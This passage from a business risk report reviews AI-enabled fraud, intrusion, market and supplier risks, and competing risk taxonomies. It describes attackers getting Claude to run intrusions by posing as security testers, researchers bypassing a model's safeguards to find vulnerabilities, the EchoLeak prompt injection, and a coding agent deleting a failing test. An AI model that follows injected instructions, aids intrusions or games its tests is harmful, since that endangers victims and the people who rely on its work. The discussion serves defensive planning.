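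AI helps with other steps too. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes models that copy trusted websites to make phishing pages, and translations that get the regional tone right as well as the grammar. AI may have its biggest advantage in scams that need long conversations. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants chatted for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. Both partners followed a plan from real scammers' playbooks. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) reports that 46% of participants complied with the AI's request, against 18% for the human's. Using AI to keep up a long conversation could also help an attacker pose as a new supplier.

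### Cloned voices and video

A deepfake is an AI-made imitation of a real person's voice or appearance. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design firm, joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee had been suspicious at first but sent the fraudsters HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers, according to Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*. The fraud came to light when the employee checked with head office. Arup said nobody had compromised its internal systems, so security software on its network may have had nothing to detect.

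Voice cloning is simpler than faking a video meeting and seems to be more common. Swiss NCSC's *Week 4*, a government bulletin from early 2026, mentions a company in the canton of Schwyz that lost several million francs to voice-cloning fraud. The bulletin describes faked video meetings as probably still experimental and too complex for widespread use.

In a much larger case announced on 5 November 2026, US prosecutors allege that three people and their accomplices targeted thousands of companies and took about $129 million. No court has convicted any of the three on these charges, and lawyers for one deny them. Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, explains how the fraud worked. The victim gets a call from a fake chief executive about a confidential deal, then one from a fake lawyer with the bank details. The second call makes the first more believable and gives the victim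 a reason not to check with anyone else. Reported losses include $5.2 million from a Florida pet food company and about $11.5 million from a British technology firm.

*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how fraudsters approached an employee at a New York investment bank, starting with an email and a confidentiality agreement. They had a handwritten script for the fake lawyer. If the employee asked whether colleagues had signed the agreement too, the lawyer would reply that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. AI made the chief executive's voice convincing, but most of the scheme didn't depend on AI, because fraudsters were using secrecy and borrowed authority long before it existed.

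The employee approved a transfer, but the bank's back office stopped it. That control works even when the fake is perfect. Prakash suggests asking a caller to turn sideways or pick up a pencil, because these movements distort some deepfakes, but this will presumably stop working as the technology improves. A company does better to call back on a number from its own directory and have someone who hasn't spoken to the caller release large payments.

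Impersonators sometimes want access instead of money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes job applicants who fake their voices in online interviews, apparently to get into company networks.

### Recorded losses

The same report gives the first official US figures for crime that involves AI. In 2025, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people and companies reported losing to all internet crime. Most of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. AI appears in only 1% of losses from business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to get a payment.

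| Type of crime | All losses in 2025 | AI-related losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Malware | $19 million | $1 million | 6.4% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The true AI share is probably higher, because victims can report only what they notice, and the FBI says many people don't realise how far AI may be involved. If the group in the $129 million case took even a third of that money in 2025, that amount alone would exceed all the losses from AI-related business email compromise in the table. Some reports may also be wrongly counted as AI-related, for example if a victim mentions AI because the scam promised profits from an AI trading program. The FBI did not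 record AI as a separate label in 2023 or 2024, so these figures can't show a trend.

### Deloitte's forecast

In its article on the four categories, Deloitte quotes a much larger number from its Center for Financial Services, which predicted in 2024 that generative AI could help push yearly US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. Deloitte describes this as 32% annual growth, but four years at that rate would bring losses to about $37 billion. Reaching $40 billion would take 34% a year.

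Deloitte's forecast covers fraud losses whether or not AI caused them, though it is easy to misread as a forecast of AI-caused losses alone. According to its method note, Deloitte scored each of the 26 types of fraud in the FBI's data for AI risk and then estimated how fast each type would grow. The starting figure is close to the FBI's total for all internet crime in 2023, so the forecast should be compared with the FBI's later totals for all internet crime.

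| Year | $12.3 billion growing at 32% | FBI total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | $16.2 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $21.4 billion | $20.9 billion |
| 2027 | $37.3 billion | not yet known |

The forecast has been fairly accurate so far, although losses grew by only 26% in 2025. At that rate, they would reach about $33 billion in 2027. They would have to grow by 38% a year to reach $40 billion.

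But a good match with the totals is poor evidence that AI is the cause. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. Since then, losses have grown by about 27% a year. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would also have predicted a large increase.

Deloitte's forecast for email fraud looks worse. In its "aggressive" scenario, losses from AI-assisted email fraud could total about $11.5 billion by 2027. If that figure is annual, it is almost four times the losses the FBI counted in 2025 from all business email compromise, with or without AI. A company that cites the $40 billion in a budget proposal should therefore describe it as a forecast of all reported internet fraud.

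### Malware and intrusion

An attacker targeting a network looks for a way in, tries stolen passwords, finds the machines that hold valuable data and copies it. The attacker may also need malware, which is software that steals data, does damage or gives an outsider control. A coding agent can do part of every step. It saves skilled attackers time and lets less skilled ones attempt tasks that used to be too difficult for them.

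Deloitte's evidence on malware is thin. Deloitte cites a study that found about 100 machine-learning models able to put harmful code on users' machines. Those models endangered people who downloaded them, so the study provides little evidence about criminals who use AI to write malware.

Victims can rarely tell whether an attacker used AI to write a program. Only 42 of the 893 malware complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI, as did only 16 of the 3,611 complaints about ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays. AI companies have better evidence because they can examine their users' requests, and several publish reports on misuse.

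Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. The attackers pretended to be doing legitimate security testing. Claude did most of the work, mainly with ordinary hacking tools, while people made a few important decisions. Its results also included passwords that did not work, so hallucination is a problem for attackers too.

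That same month, Google described malware that queries a language model while it runs, for example to rewrite its own code. Rewriting its code could help it get past software that looks for known malicious code, though some of the examples were still experimental. A month earlier, OpenAI had concluded that attackers were mostly adding AI to their existing methods to work faster.

Each company sees only the misuse it catches on its own service and chooses which cases to publish. None can observe an attacker who runs an open model on a private computer, the setup Czybik and colleagues used. Agents have also become much more capable since late 2025, so these reports may understate what attackers can do now.

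### Finding flaws in software

Attackers often get in through a software flaw that the maker hasn't fixed or that the victim hasn't patched. Finding such a flaw used to take a specialist days or weeks of reading code and trying unusual inputs. AI greatly reduces this work. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that the year's count of newly recorded flaws had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. According to Krebs on Security, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026.

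These counts mostly reflect flaws that somebody reported so that the maker could fix them. An attacker who finds a flaw has good reason not to report it. An increase in recorded flaws may therefore mean that defenders are finding more of the flaws that already existed.

VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, the number exploited has doubled too, to about 1,400 so far in 2026. Attackers may yet exploit more of these flaws, since some are only a few weeks old. A company that can't install every update at once can start with updates for flaws that attackers are known to exploit and for systems that anyone on the internet can reach.

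### Known attacks and new ones

Rich Baich's comment to Deloitte that AI changes only "speed and impact" fits most of this evidence. Attackers used fake executives, urgent payment requests and password-reset emails before generative AI existed. Even the agent in Anthropic's report followed the usual steps of an intrusion. On this view, a company mostly needs to be faster and more consistent in applying the controls it already has, such as a second login step and limits on what each account can reach.

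The other view is that a large enough fall in cost makes new attacks practical. At $30 an hour, a personalized email that takes seven minutes to write costs $3.50, so the attacker has to expect more than that from each target. At 3 cents, nearly every email address is worth trying, including those at a ten-person firm that no skilled fraudster would have bothered to research. Cloned voices also defeat a check that used to work well, recognizing a colleague's voice.

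Both views seem partly right. AI has added few new kinds of attack so far, but it weakens controls that worked only because attacks took a lot of effort. Staff who have learned to spot phishing by its bad grammar will miss a fluent email, and a mention of a current project no longer suggests that the sender is a colleague. Companies should look for such controls first, since the others need less change.

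### Who gains more

Defenders can use the same tools. JPMorgan Chase uses language models to look for signs of email fraud, and Deloitte says AI can scan for vulnerabilities and prioritize risks for security teams.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI that finds software flaws depends on who searches first and how quickly the flaws are fixed. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an AI tool can find 80 of them. If the developer runs the tool before release and fixes all 80, an attacker with the same tool finds nothing. If the developer has time to fix only 30, the attacker finds 50. A somewhat better tool would also help the attacker, but in this example slow repairs help more.

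Developers have some lasting advantages over attackers. They have the original code, can test it before anyone else sees it, and may get access to models or features that AI companies withhold from the public. But attackers don't have to repair anything and can tolerate many failed attempts.

A company that uses the software is also at risk between the release of a fix and its installation, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong. If that takes attackers 30 days, a company that installs updates within 14 days is safe from this method. If AI cuts the time to two days, the same company is exposed for up to 12 days. It may have to install urgent updates faster and accept that one will occasionally break something.

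Fraud is harder to fix with software updates because it relies on deceiving employees. AI filters may catch more phishing, but attackers can keep rewording their messages at 3 cents each. Here the defender's advantage comes mostly from rules about who can move money, which cost little and don't require anyone to recognise a fake. Hospitals and factories with old equipment are in a weaker position, since AI can find flaws in software whose maker no longer issues fixes. They can disconnect these machines from the internet or replace them, but replacement may take years.

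## Market conditions: regulation, suppliers, computing power and returns

Deloitte's market risk category includes conditions such as a government withdrawing a model or a supplier going bankrupt, and describes many of them as "largely outside of organizations' control". A company can change its payment rules to stop someone posing as an executive, but it can't prevent these events. They can cause a loss even if nobody attacks the company and its AI works well. When a company has planned a process or budget around a law, price or service that then changes, it has to redo the work, pay more or stop offering something.

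In risk-management terms, a market risk combines a threat outside the company with a vulnerability inside it, such as having only one supplier. Controls therefore rarely make a market event less likely, but they can reduce the company's financial losses when one occurs.

### US rules in 2025 and 2026

Deloitte's example of regulatory uncertainty is Executive Order 14110, from 2023, which directed US agencies to collect reports from organisations that developed, acquired or possessed advanced models or computing clusters. A new administration rescinded the order in 2025, ending the reporting duties. A developer that had hired staff to prepare the reports had wasted some money. The duties didn't apply to a typical company that buys a chatbot, so the repeal probably cost it nothing.

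On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

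Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the order as explicitly barring mandatory licensing. The wording is narrower, in that the section doesn't authorise licensing but leaves the government's other powers in place. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

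Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replies that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code, though the company is not a neutral judge of this. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a filter against the technique.

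### What customers of the withdrawn models faced

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and covered all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

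Suppose an insurer's claims tool used Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, recommends several steps:

1. Find every program that uses the model, including software from other vendors. A tool that automatically adopts the latest model may have switched to Fable 5 without anyone at the insurer deciding to.
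2. Check whether company policy, customer contracts or insurance regulation require a review of the substitute model.
3. Turn off the connections or redirect them. Anthropic's older model, Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.
4. Find out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the withdrawn model, even indirectly through another program.
5. Record when access stopped and which model replaced it.

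Fable 5 came back on 1 July, though customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. It returned with a new filter that flagged harmless coding requests more often, and the service sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. McCann (2026) adds in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that standard enterprise accounts had to pay for all their use of Fable 5 with credits, and that the model didn't work until someone activated the credits.

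Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* calls reliance on a single model "a fatal liability", and McCann describes European and Asian businesses locked out of their AI infrastructure for 19 days. Neither gives a figure for customers' losses. Most losses were probably modest, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. Losing a model after two years of building on it would cost far more.

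The precedent may matter more than the 19 days. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. It launched the model widely only after the administration agreed in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the government now in effect runs a licensing system. The centre is an advocacy group and a strong critic of Trump, but it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

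Customers can't plan around unpublished rules, whether or not those rules amount to "licensing". The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but kept it secret. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear which models the framework covers, and Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* asks whether a business customer could find out. Customers outside the United States have the most reason to worry because the directive targeted foreign nationals. An industry source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expects them to find it harder to commit to American AI.

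### The EU timetable

The European Union publishes its rules years before they apply, but it can still change the dates. The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

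An employer planning a screening tool at the end of 2025 could therefore pay for compliance work up to 16 months early, or wait and risk missing the original deadline. It made sense to start with work useful in either case, such as listing the company's AI systems and recording their decisions.

### Dependence on suppliers

A company is locked in when leaving a supplier would cost more than accepting higher prices or worse service. With AI, this cost builds up gradually. Staff write prompts that suit one model, engineers use the supplier's own tools to connect it to the company's files, and nobody checks whether another model would work. Deloitte warns that companies may end up paying for obsolete capabilities, or choose a vendor whose products don't work with later technology.

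Suppliers can also change their terms. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. An accountancy firm that had promised its clients immediate deletion would have had to renegotiate that promise or use a different model.

Some suppliers fail. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said the service will keep running and the buyer will receive user data, except the accounts and data of under-18s.

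Character.AI was a consumer service, but a business that stores documents or chat records with a failing supplier has a similar problem. Even if the business checked the supplier's security carefully, its data may end up with a buyer it has never checked. A contract can require the supplier to delete or return the data, but a bankrupt supplier may have few staff left to do it. The business is safer if it keeps its own copies and has the supplier routinely delete old records.

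Financial authorities are more concerned that many firms rely on the same few suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, warned in November 2024 that the markets for AI chips, cloud services and ready-made models are highly concentrated, so trouble at one provider could disrupt many financial firms. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and insurers to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions.

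Concentration among suppliers can also undermine a company's backup plan. If a large supplier goes down, thousands of customers may turn to the same rival at once, and the rival may not have enough computing power for all of them.

### Computing power and electricity

In 2025, Deloitte estimated that data centres used 6% to 8% of US electricity and could need 11% to 15% by 2030. The starting point is uncertain, and Facilities Dive reported another Deloitte forecast of 6%, or about 260 terawatt-hours, for 2026. From that level, the share would have to grow by 16% to 26% a year to reach the 2030 range. The US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in late 2024 that data centres would use 6.7% to 12% by 2028, and Deloitte's projection is more consistent with the upper part of that range. Elsewhere, Deloitte acknowledges that forecasts of AI's electricity demand vary widely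 and that this uncertainty makes overbuilding more likely.

Prices have already risen in Northern Virginia, Columbus and Pittsburgh, where Deloitte reports that limited electricity can delay new data centres. All three areas belong to PJM, the largest US grid, which holds auctions to pay power stations for being available. The auction price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning June 2024 and $329.17 for the year beginning June 2026. For a data centre that constantly draws one megawatt, the increase raises the yearly cost of this availability from about $11,000 to $120,000.

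The increase in electricity prices, about 1.25 cents per kilowatt-hour, has little effect on the price of AI. If an AI chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, running it costs about 2 cents more per hour, while renting such a chip usually costs dollars per hour. Electricity shortages are therefore more likely to affect AI customers by delaying new data centres, which leaves suppliers short of capacity. Deloitte also reports delays in getting generators, transformers and servers.

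A supplier with too little capacity has to ration it. In July 2026, Android Authority reported that Anthropic had cut the time subscriptions would include Fable 5 from two weeks to one. An Anthropic engineer suggested that the model would return to standard plans when "capacity allows". Until then, subscribers had to pay $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, an insurer would pay $2,000 a month to draft 20,000 letters, each with 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

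Companies that buy hardware instead have to deal with the electricity problem themselves. Deloitte describes a translation and dubbing business that bought a small cluster of AI chips, expecting to save 60% to 70% compared with the cloud. It hadn't allowed for power and cooling, and eventually kept only the simpler work on its own machines.

### Uncertain returns

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. AI may still have been useful to the rest, since some may have saved time without earning more and others may not have measured the effect.

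The insurer's return on AI-drafted letters can easily shrink. Suppose an employee who earns $30 an hour needs ten minutes to write a letter by hand, which costs $5.00. With AI, the employee spends six minutes checking and correcting a draft ($3.00), and the model costs 10 cents, so the insurer saves $1.90 per letter, or $38,000 a month. If the supplier doubles its price, the saving falls to $36,000. If errors in the drafts raise the checking time to nine minutes, the saving falls to $8,000 at the original price. Even the full $38,000 raises profit only if the insurer handles more claims with the same staff or spends less on wages.

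A poor return on an AI project is mostly an ordinary business risk. Companies also lose money on new warehouses and accounting software, and the same controls apply: a small trial, a target agreed in advance and a date for stopping. Poor returns fit badly in a category of conditions outside the company's control, because managers choose the project and decide how much checking the output needs. In a risk register, the risk should probably belong to whoever approved the spending.

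Deloitte's evidence for this heading is a survey in which about a third of respondents thought that failure to achieve the expected value could slow the adoption of generative AI across the whole market over the next two years. This is an opinion about the market, so it doesn't show how often companies' own projects disappoint.

Suppliers' returns fit the market category better. Deloitte's *TMT predictions 2025* put investment in generative AI at ten or more times the return, "at least for now". A supplier that can't earn back its investment may raise prices, drop products or close, and its customers can do little about it.

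### Contracts, backups and exit plans

A contract can reduce the cost of some of these events. The insurer can ask for a cap on price rises, notice before a model changes, a refund of prepaid fees if the service stops, and the return of its data. But it would probably have had little recourse over the June withdrawal. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that most AI contracts let the provider suspend its service to comply with regulation. No clause can oblige a supplier to break the law, so the insurer also needs another way to process claims.

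An older model from the same supplier was an adequate backup in June. It would have been a poor one on 16 July, when some users had more errors than usual across Claude models for three hours and 45 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). The table compares three kinds of backup, including how each would fare under a hypothetical order against all leading American models.

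| Event | Older model from the same supplier | Model from a second US supplier | Open model on the company's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Errors across Claude models, July 2026 | Unreliable | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier closes | No | Yes | Yes |
| US order against all leading American models | No | No | Probably |

A second supplier receives company data, so it needs its own security review, and it may use the same cloud as the first. An open model avoids both problems but may be less capable, and the company has to run it.

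Forrester's *Total Recall* recommends that a company list every process that depends on a single model, and place software between its programs and the models so that engineers can redirect work to another provider. The software makes switching quick, but a prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another, so Forrester also advises testing a backup model before the company needs it. The insurer can run this test with the same fixed set of questions it uses to check its main model for drift.

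How much to spend on a backup depends on how well the company can manage without the model. Suppose the insurer expects to lose its main model for 19 days once every five years. If each day costs $5,000 in overtime, the expected loss is $19,000 a year, and a tested backup that costs $12,000 a year is worth having. If staff can manage with an older model at an extra cost of $500 a day, the expected loss is $1,900 a year, which is less than the backup costs. The five-year figure is little more than a guess, because the first known case was in June 2026.

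An exit plan covers leaving a supplier for good. It sets out who decides to leave, which data the company must get back, which model takes over and how long the move should take. The insurer can test part of the plan by turning off its main model for an afternoon. If staff wrote the letters by hand until last year, making sure some of them can still do so may be the cheapest backup.

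## Other ways of dividing the same risks

The insurer's four losses were the medical file pasted into a personal chatbot account, the invented policy clause, the claim made with a cloned voice and the supplier's price rise. Deloitte's scheme puts each in a different category. Other organisations sort AI risks by different rules, so they group the same losses differently or leave some out. The rule affects which losses managers consider together and who has to deal with each one.

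### Risks to companies that don't use AI

The consulting firm McKinsey has eight categories of generative AI risk. In McKinsey's *Implementing generative AI with speed and safety*, half of them are "inbound", meaning that they affect a company whether or not it uses AI:

- Security threats: AI-assisted malware makes attacks more frequent and more sophisticated.
- Malicious use: somebody damages the company's reputation with deepfakes of its representatives or branding.
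- Third-party risk: suppliers use AI in ways the company doesn't know about.
- Intellectual property infringement: AI developers copy the company's text, images or music into their training data.

The article's description of Executive Order 14110 as current is out of date, but the distinction still helps managers work out which risks they would avoid by not adopting AI. The insurer would avoid invented policy clauses but would still face cloned-voice fraud. McKinsey recommends checking inbound risks first and repeating the check at least twice a year. A company that wants to use AI then rates each planned use against each category of risk.

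Unapproved use of AI is hard to classify. An insurer's employee can paste a medical file into a personal AI account even if the insurer has never bought any AI, so the leak seems to be inbound by McKinsey's definition. But it starts inside the company, and managers can do far more about it than about a stranger's phone call. The four inbound risks also leave out economic conditions. For example, a factory that uses no AI may pay more for electricity because of new data centres.

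### Weaknesses and misused strengths

Another consulting firm, Arthur D. Little, separates what AI does badly from the harm people can do with AI that works well. *Be Careful Out There*, by Meige, Huczok and Eagar, lists three shortcomings: bias, hallucination and "shallowness", which means failing at subtle or complex tasks. It classes "nefarious usage", such as deepfakes and propaganda, and cybersecurity as manipulated strengths.

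This division helps a company think about how better models could change its risks. A better model should make fewer mistakes, but it may also write more convincing phishing emails. Meige and colleagues expect shallowness to diminish, though they doubt that hallucination will ever disappear completely. An insurer that waits a year for a better model might get fewer invented policy clauses, but it should expect cloned voices to improve over the same year.

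Meige and colleagues also put prompt injection, data privacy and copyright under manipulated strengths, but none of them fits well there. Prompt injection works because a model can't reliably separate instructions from data, which is a weakness. Attacks have succeeded less often as models have improved, whereas we would expect the opposite if prompt injection were mainly a misused strength. A more capable agent can do more damage once an attack succeeds, though, so part of the risk grows with the model's abilities. The risk from the pasted medical file depends little on the model's strengths or weaknesses.

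### What comes with the technology and what a company chooses

van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom (2026), in *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*, base their division on 62 interviews with data and technology executives from 41 organisations. The paper is a briefing from MIT CISR. It separates "embedded" risks, which come with the technology before a company decides how to use it, from "enacted" risks, which result from the company's own choices.

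The main example is a manager who asks an AI to draft a job advertisement. The embedded risks are that the model may repeat outdated requirements or make up new ones, because it has learned from millions of old advertisements. The manager may also create enacted risks by giving the model too little context, pasting confidential plans into the prompt or publishing the draft without checking it.

A company can reduce embedded risks by choosing suppliers carefully, testing their models independently and asking for notice of changes. One executive told the researchers that, because of AI, the company now met vendors every quarter to discuss their plans, which it had never done before. Enacted risks need internal rules and controls. Some of the organisations let employees use generative AI only if they have the expertise to challenge its output.

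This makes the division especially useful for assigning work, but many losses have both kinds of cause. The model's tendency to invent policy clauses is embedded, while the decision to let claims handlers rely on unchecked answers is enacted. The insurer could list these separately in its risk register, assigning the first to the purchasing department and the second to the claims manager.

The boundary also moves when a company does more of the work itself. If the insurer fine-tunes its own model, the choice of training examples becomes an enacted risk. Van der Meulen and colleagues warn of "autonomy creep", in which a company keeps expanding what its agents are allowed to do without reconsidering who is responsible. For example, if one agent is allowed to change suppliers' bank details and another to release small payments, together they could pay a fraudster, although nobody approved that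 combination.

The scheme covers only AI that the company itself uses, so a cloned-voice call is neither embedded nor enacted. A company that relied on the scheme alone would have no category for a fraud like the one against Arup.

### Technical layers and stages

In its technology trends report for 2026, Deloitte divides AI security risks into four technical layers. The data layer covers information that models handle during training, testing and use. The model layer covers a model's design, its parameters and the way developers train and test it. The application layer covers the programs through which people and other systems use the model, and the infrastructure layer covers the hardware and networks underneath.

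Many large companies already divide their technical staff roughly this way, so the layers make it easy to find someone to repair a fault. They work less well for an attack that crosses several layers. In EchoLeak, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents (data), the model followed the email's instructions (model), and an image in the answer sent the stolen details out (application). If the insurer gave such an attack only to its model team, it might overlook the easiest fix, which is for the application team to block images from unknown addresses. The team can do this even if nobody can make the model fully reliable.

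Deloitte discusses shadow AI and deepfakes outside the four layers. A price rise does not fit any of them either, because the infrastructure layer covers the security of the equipment, not its cost.

IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a public catalogue, sorts risks mostly by stage. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) lists the atlas's groups as input, inference (running the finished model), output, agentic and non-technical. The last two aren't stages, which suggests that some risks didn't fit a division by stage.

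Dividing risks by stage suits developers, who can look up what to check before they move on to the next stage. It can also separate poisoned training data from an altered help page that a finished system retrieves, two problems that Deloitte's data layer combines. But regulators usually organise their rules by type of harm, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out. If a regulator asks how the insurer prevents discrimination, the insurer has to collect the answer from several stages.

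A problem may also appear at a different stage from the one where it began. Galdon Clavell and colleagues match leaks of personal data to an IBM entry called "revealing personal information in output", but in a retrieval system, the original mistake may be a file permission that someone set years earlier.

### The work of a security team

NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) organises its guidance into three "focus areas", based on what a security team needs to do. Secure means protecting the organisation's AI systems, Defend means using AI to improve its cybersecurity, and Thwart means resisting attackers who use AI. At the insurer, protecting the claims chatbot would come under Secure, using AI to sort security alerts under Defend, and preparing for AI-written phishing under Thwart.

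Defend has no counterpart among Deloitte's four categories because it starts from a benefit. It also includes the problems that come with that benefit, such as an alert-sorting tool dismissing a real attack, so a manager thinking of buying the tool can consider both together.

NIST draws the three areas as overlapping circles and expects every organisation to deal with all of them. The alert-sorting tool belongs to Defend because of what it does, and to Secure because an attacker may try to manipulate it. This overlap causes few problems because the draft is a grid. Each row is an outcome from NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and each column is a focus area, so an outcome that matters in all three areas is listed only once.

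Ranking the outcomes proved harder. The draft gave every outcome a priority from 1 to 3 in each focus area. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on it. Some readers asked what it meant for the same outcome to have different priorities in different areas. The name of the lowest level, "foundational", also caused confusion, because foundational work may be the most critical for some organisations.

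NIST's *Discussion Essay* (April 2026) favours removing the priorities altogether, partly because sectors differ and AI changes quickly. It also warns that a low priority in the guidance could make it harder for an organisation to justify spending on something it considers critical. A company that adopts the three areas will probably have to set its own priorities.

There seems to be no later draft. In mid-November 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's page, still gave its status as "Reviewing Comments". (NIST now writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where it used to write "AI".)

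The profile covers only cybersecurity, so a supplier's price rise is outside its scope. Megas and colleagues mention confident wrong answers among the risks of AI, but a company can't rely on a cybersecurity profile to manage the quality of its chatbot's answers.

### Attackers' goals and methods

Security testers need more detail than any of these schemes provides. ATLAS, a catalogue from the US research organisation MITRE, arranges attacks on AI systems by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve) and technique (how). Chang and colleagues at Cisco use a similar arrangement, with 19 objectives and 40 techniques, most of which have more detailed variants. For instance, the objective "goal hijacking" includes the technique of indirect prompt injection, and in one variant of that technique the attacker disguises the instructions.

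A tester can turn each variant into a trial attack and record whether it worked. A company mainly worried about stolen customer data can start with the objectives that involve data theft. This level of detail is much less useful to a board deciding how to divide a budget.

Cisco's hierarchy gives each technique one main objective, although many techniques serve several. "Detection evasion" is listed under supply chain compromise, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that it helps with nearly all the other objectives. A tester who looked only under data theft would miss it. Technique 1.3 also has two names, "multi-agent prompt injection" in the main text and "goal manipulation" in the appendix. This is a problem because the scheme is meant to help companies exchange incident reports, and two companies could use the same number for different attacks.

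One of the 19 objectives covers harmful, misleading or inaccurate content, including hallucination. The invented policy clause therefore fits the scheme, even though nobody intended to produce it.

Chang and colleagues criticise ATLAS for gaps in its coverage of agents and for relying on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones. This reliance may help a company with a small budget, which can start with methods that people have already used. Cisco, which sells AI security products, gives full marks on all seven points of its comparison only to its own framework. Other catalogues are expanding their coverage of agents, including the draft taxonomy of attacks that NIST (2026) released on 9 November.

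### Who caused the harm, and when

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from many other frameworks and classifies each by its cause. According to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, the causal taxonomy covers whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. These distinctions give eight possible combinations.

| Event | Caused by | Intentional? | Timing |
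|---|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model on unrepresentative data by mistake | Human | No | Before deployment |
| An attacker poisons the training data | Human | Yes | Before deployment |
| An employee pastes a medical file into a chatbot | Human | No | After deployment |
| A fraudster uses a cloned voice | Human | Yes | After deployment |
| A chatbot invents a policy clause | AI | No | After deployment |

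The two human mistakes need different controls from the two attacks. The timing shows whether the supplier or the user had the better chance to prevent the harm. The supplier's price rise fits badly because it was deliberate but not meant to cause harm.

Intent is also hard to judge when an AI is the cause. If a coding agent deletes a test that its program keeps failing, people may disagree about whether it did so intentionally.

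A bigger difficulty is that a company often doesn't know the cause at first. A wrong refund limit, for example, may come from a hallucination, an outdated page or an attacker's edit, each a different combination of cause and intent. The insurer has to investigate before it can classify the incident this way, but it needs to assign someone immediately. A causal taxonomy is therefore better for analysing past incidents than for directing the first response.

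Policy researchers often use a simpler division into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. Misuse means that people use AI to do harm, and malfunction means that a system fails without anyone intending it to. Systemic risks come from widespread use across an economy or society, such as many banks depending on the same few AI suppliers. This division suits a government, which has to consider harm to everyone. The cloned voice is misuse and the invented clause is a malfunction, but one supplier's price rise is hardly a systemic risk, even if it costs the insurer a lot.

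### Four organising principles

Galdon Clavell and colleagues work for Eticas, a company that audits AI systems. They compared 18 frameworks and found four ways of organising risk:

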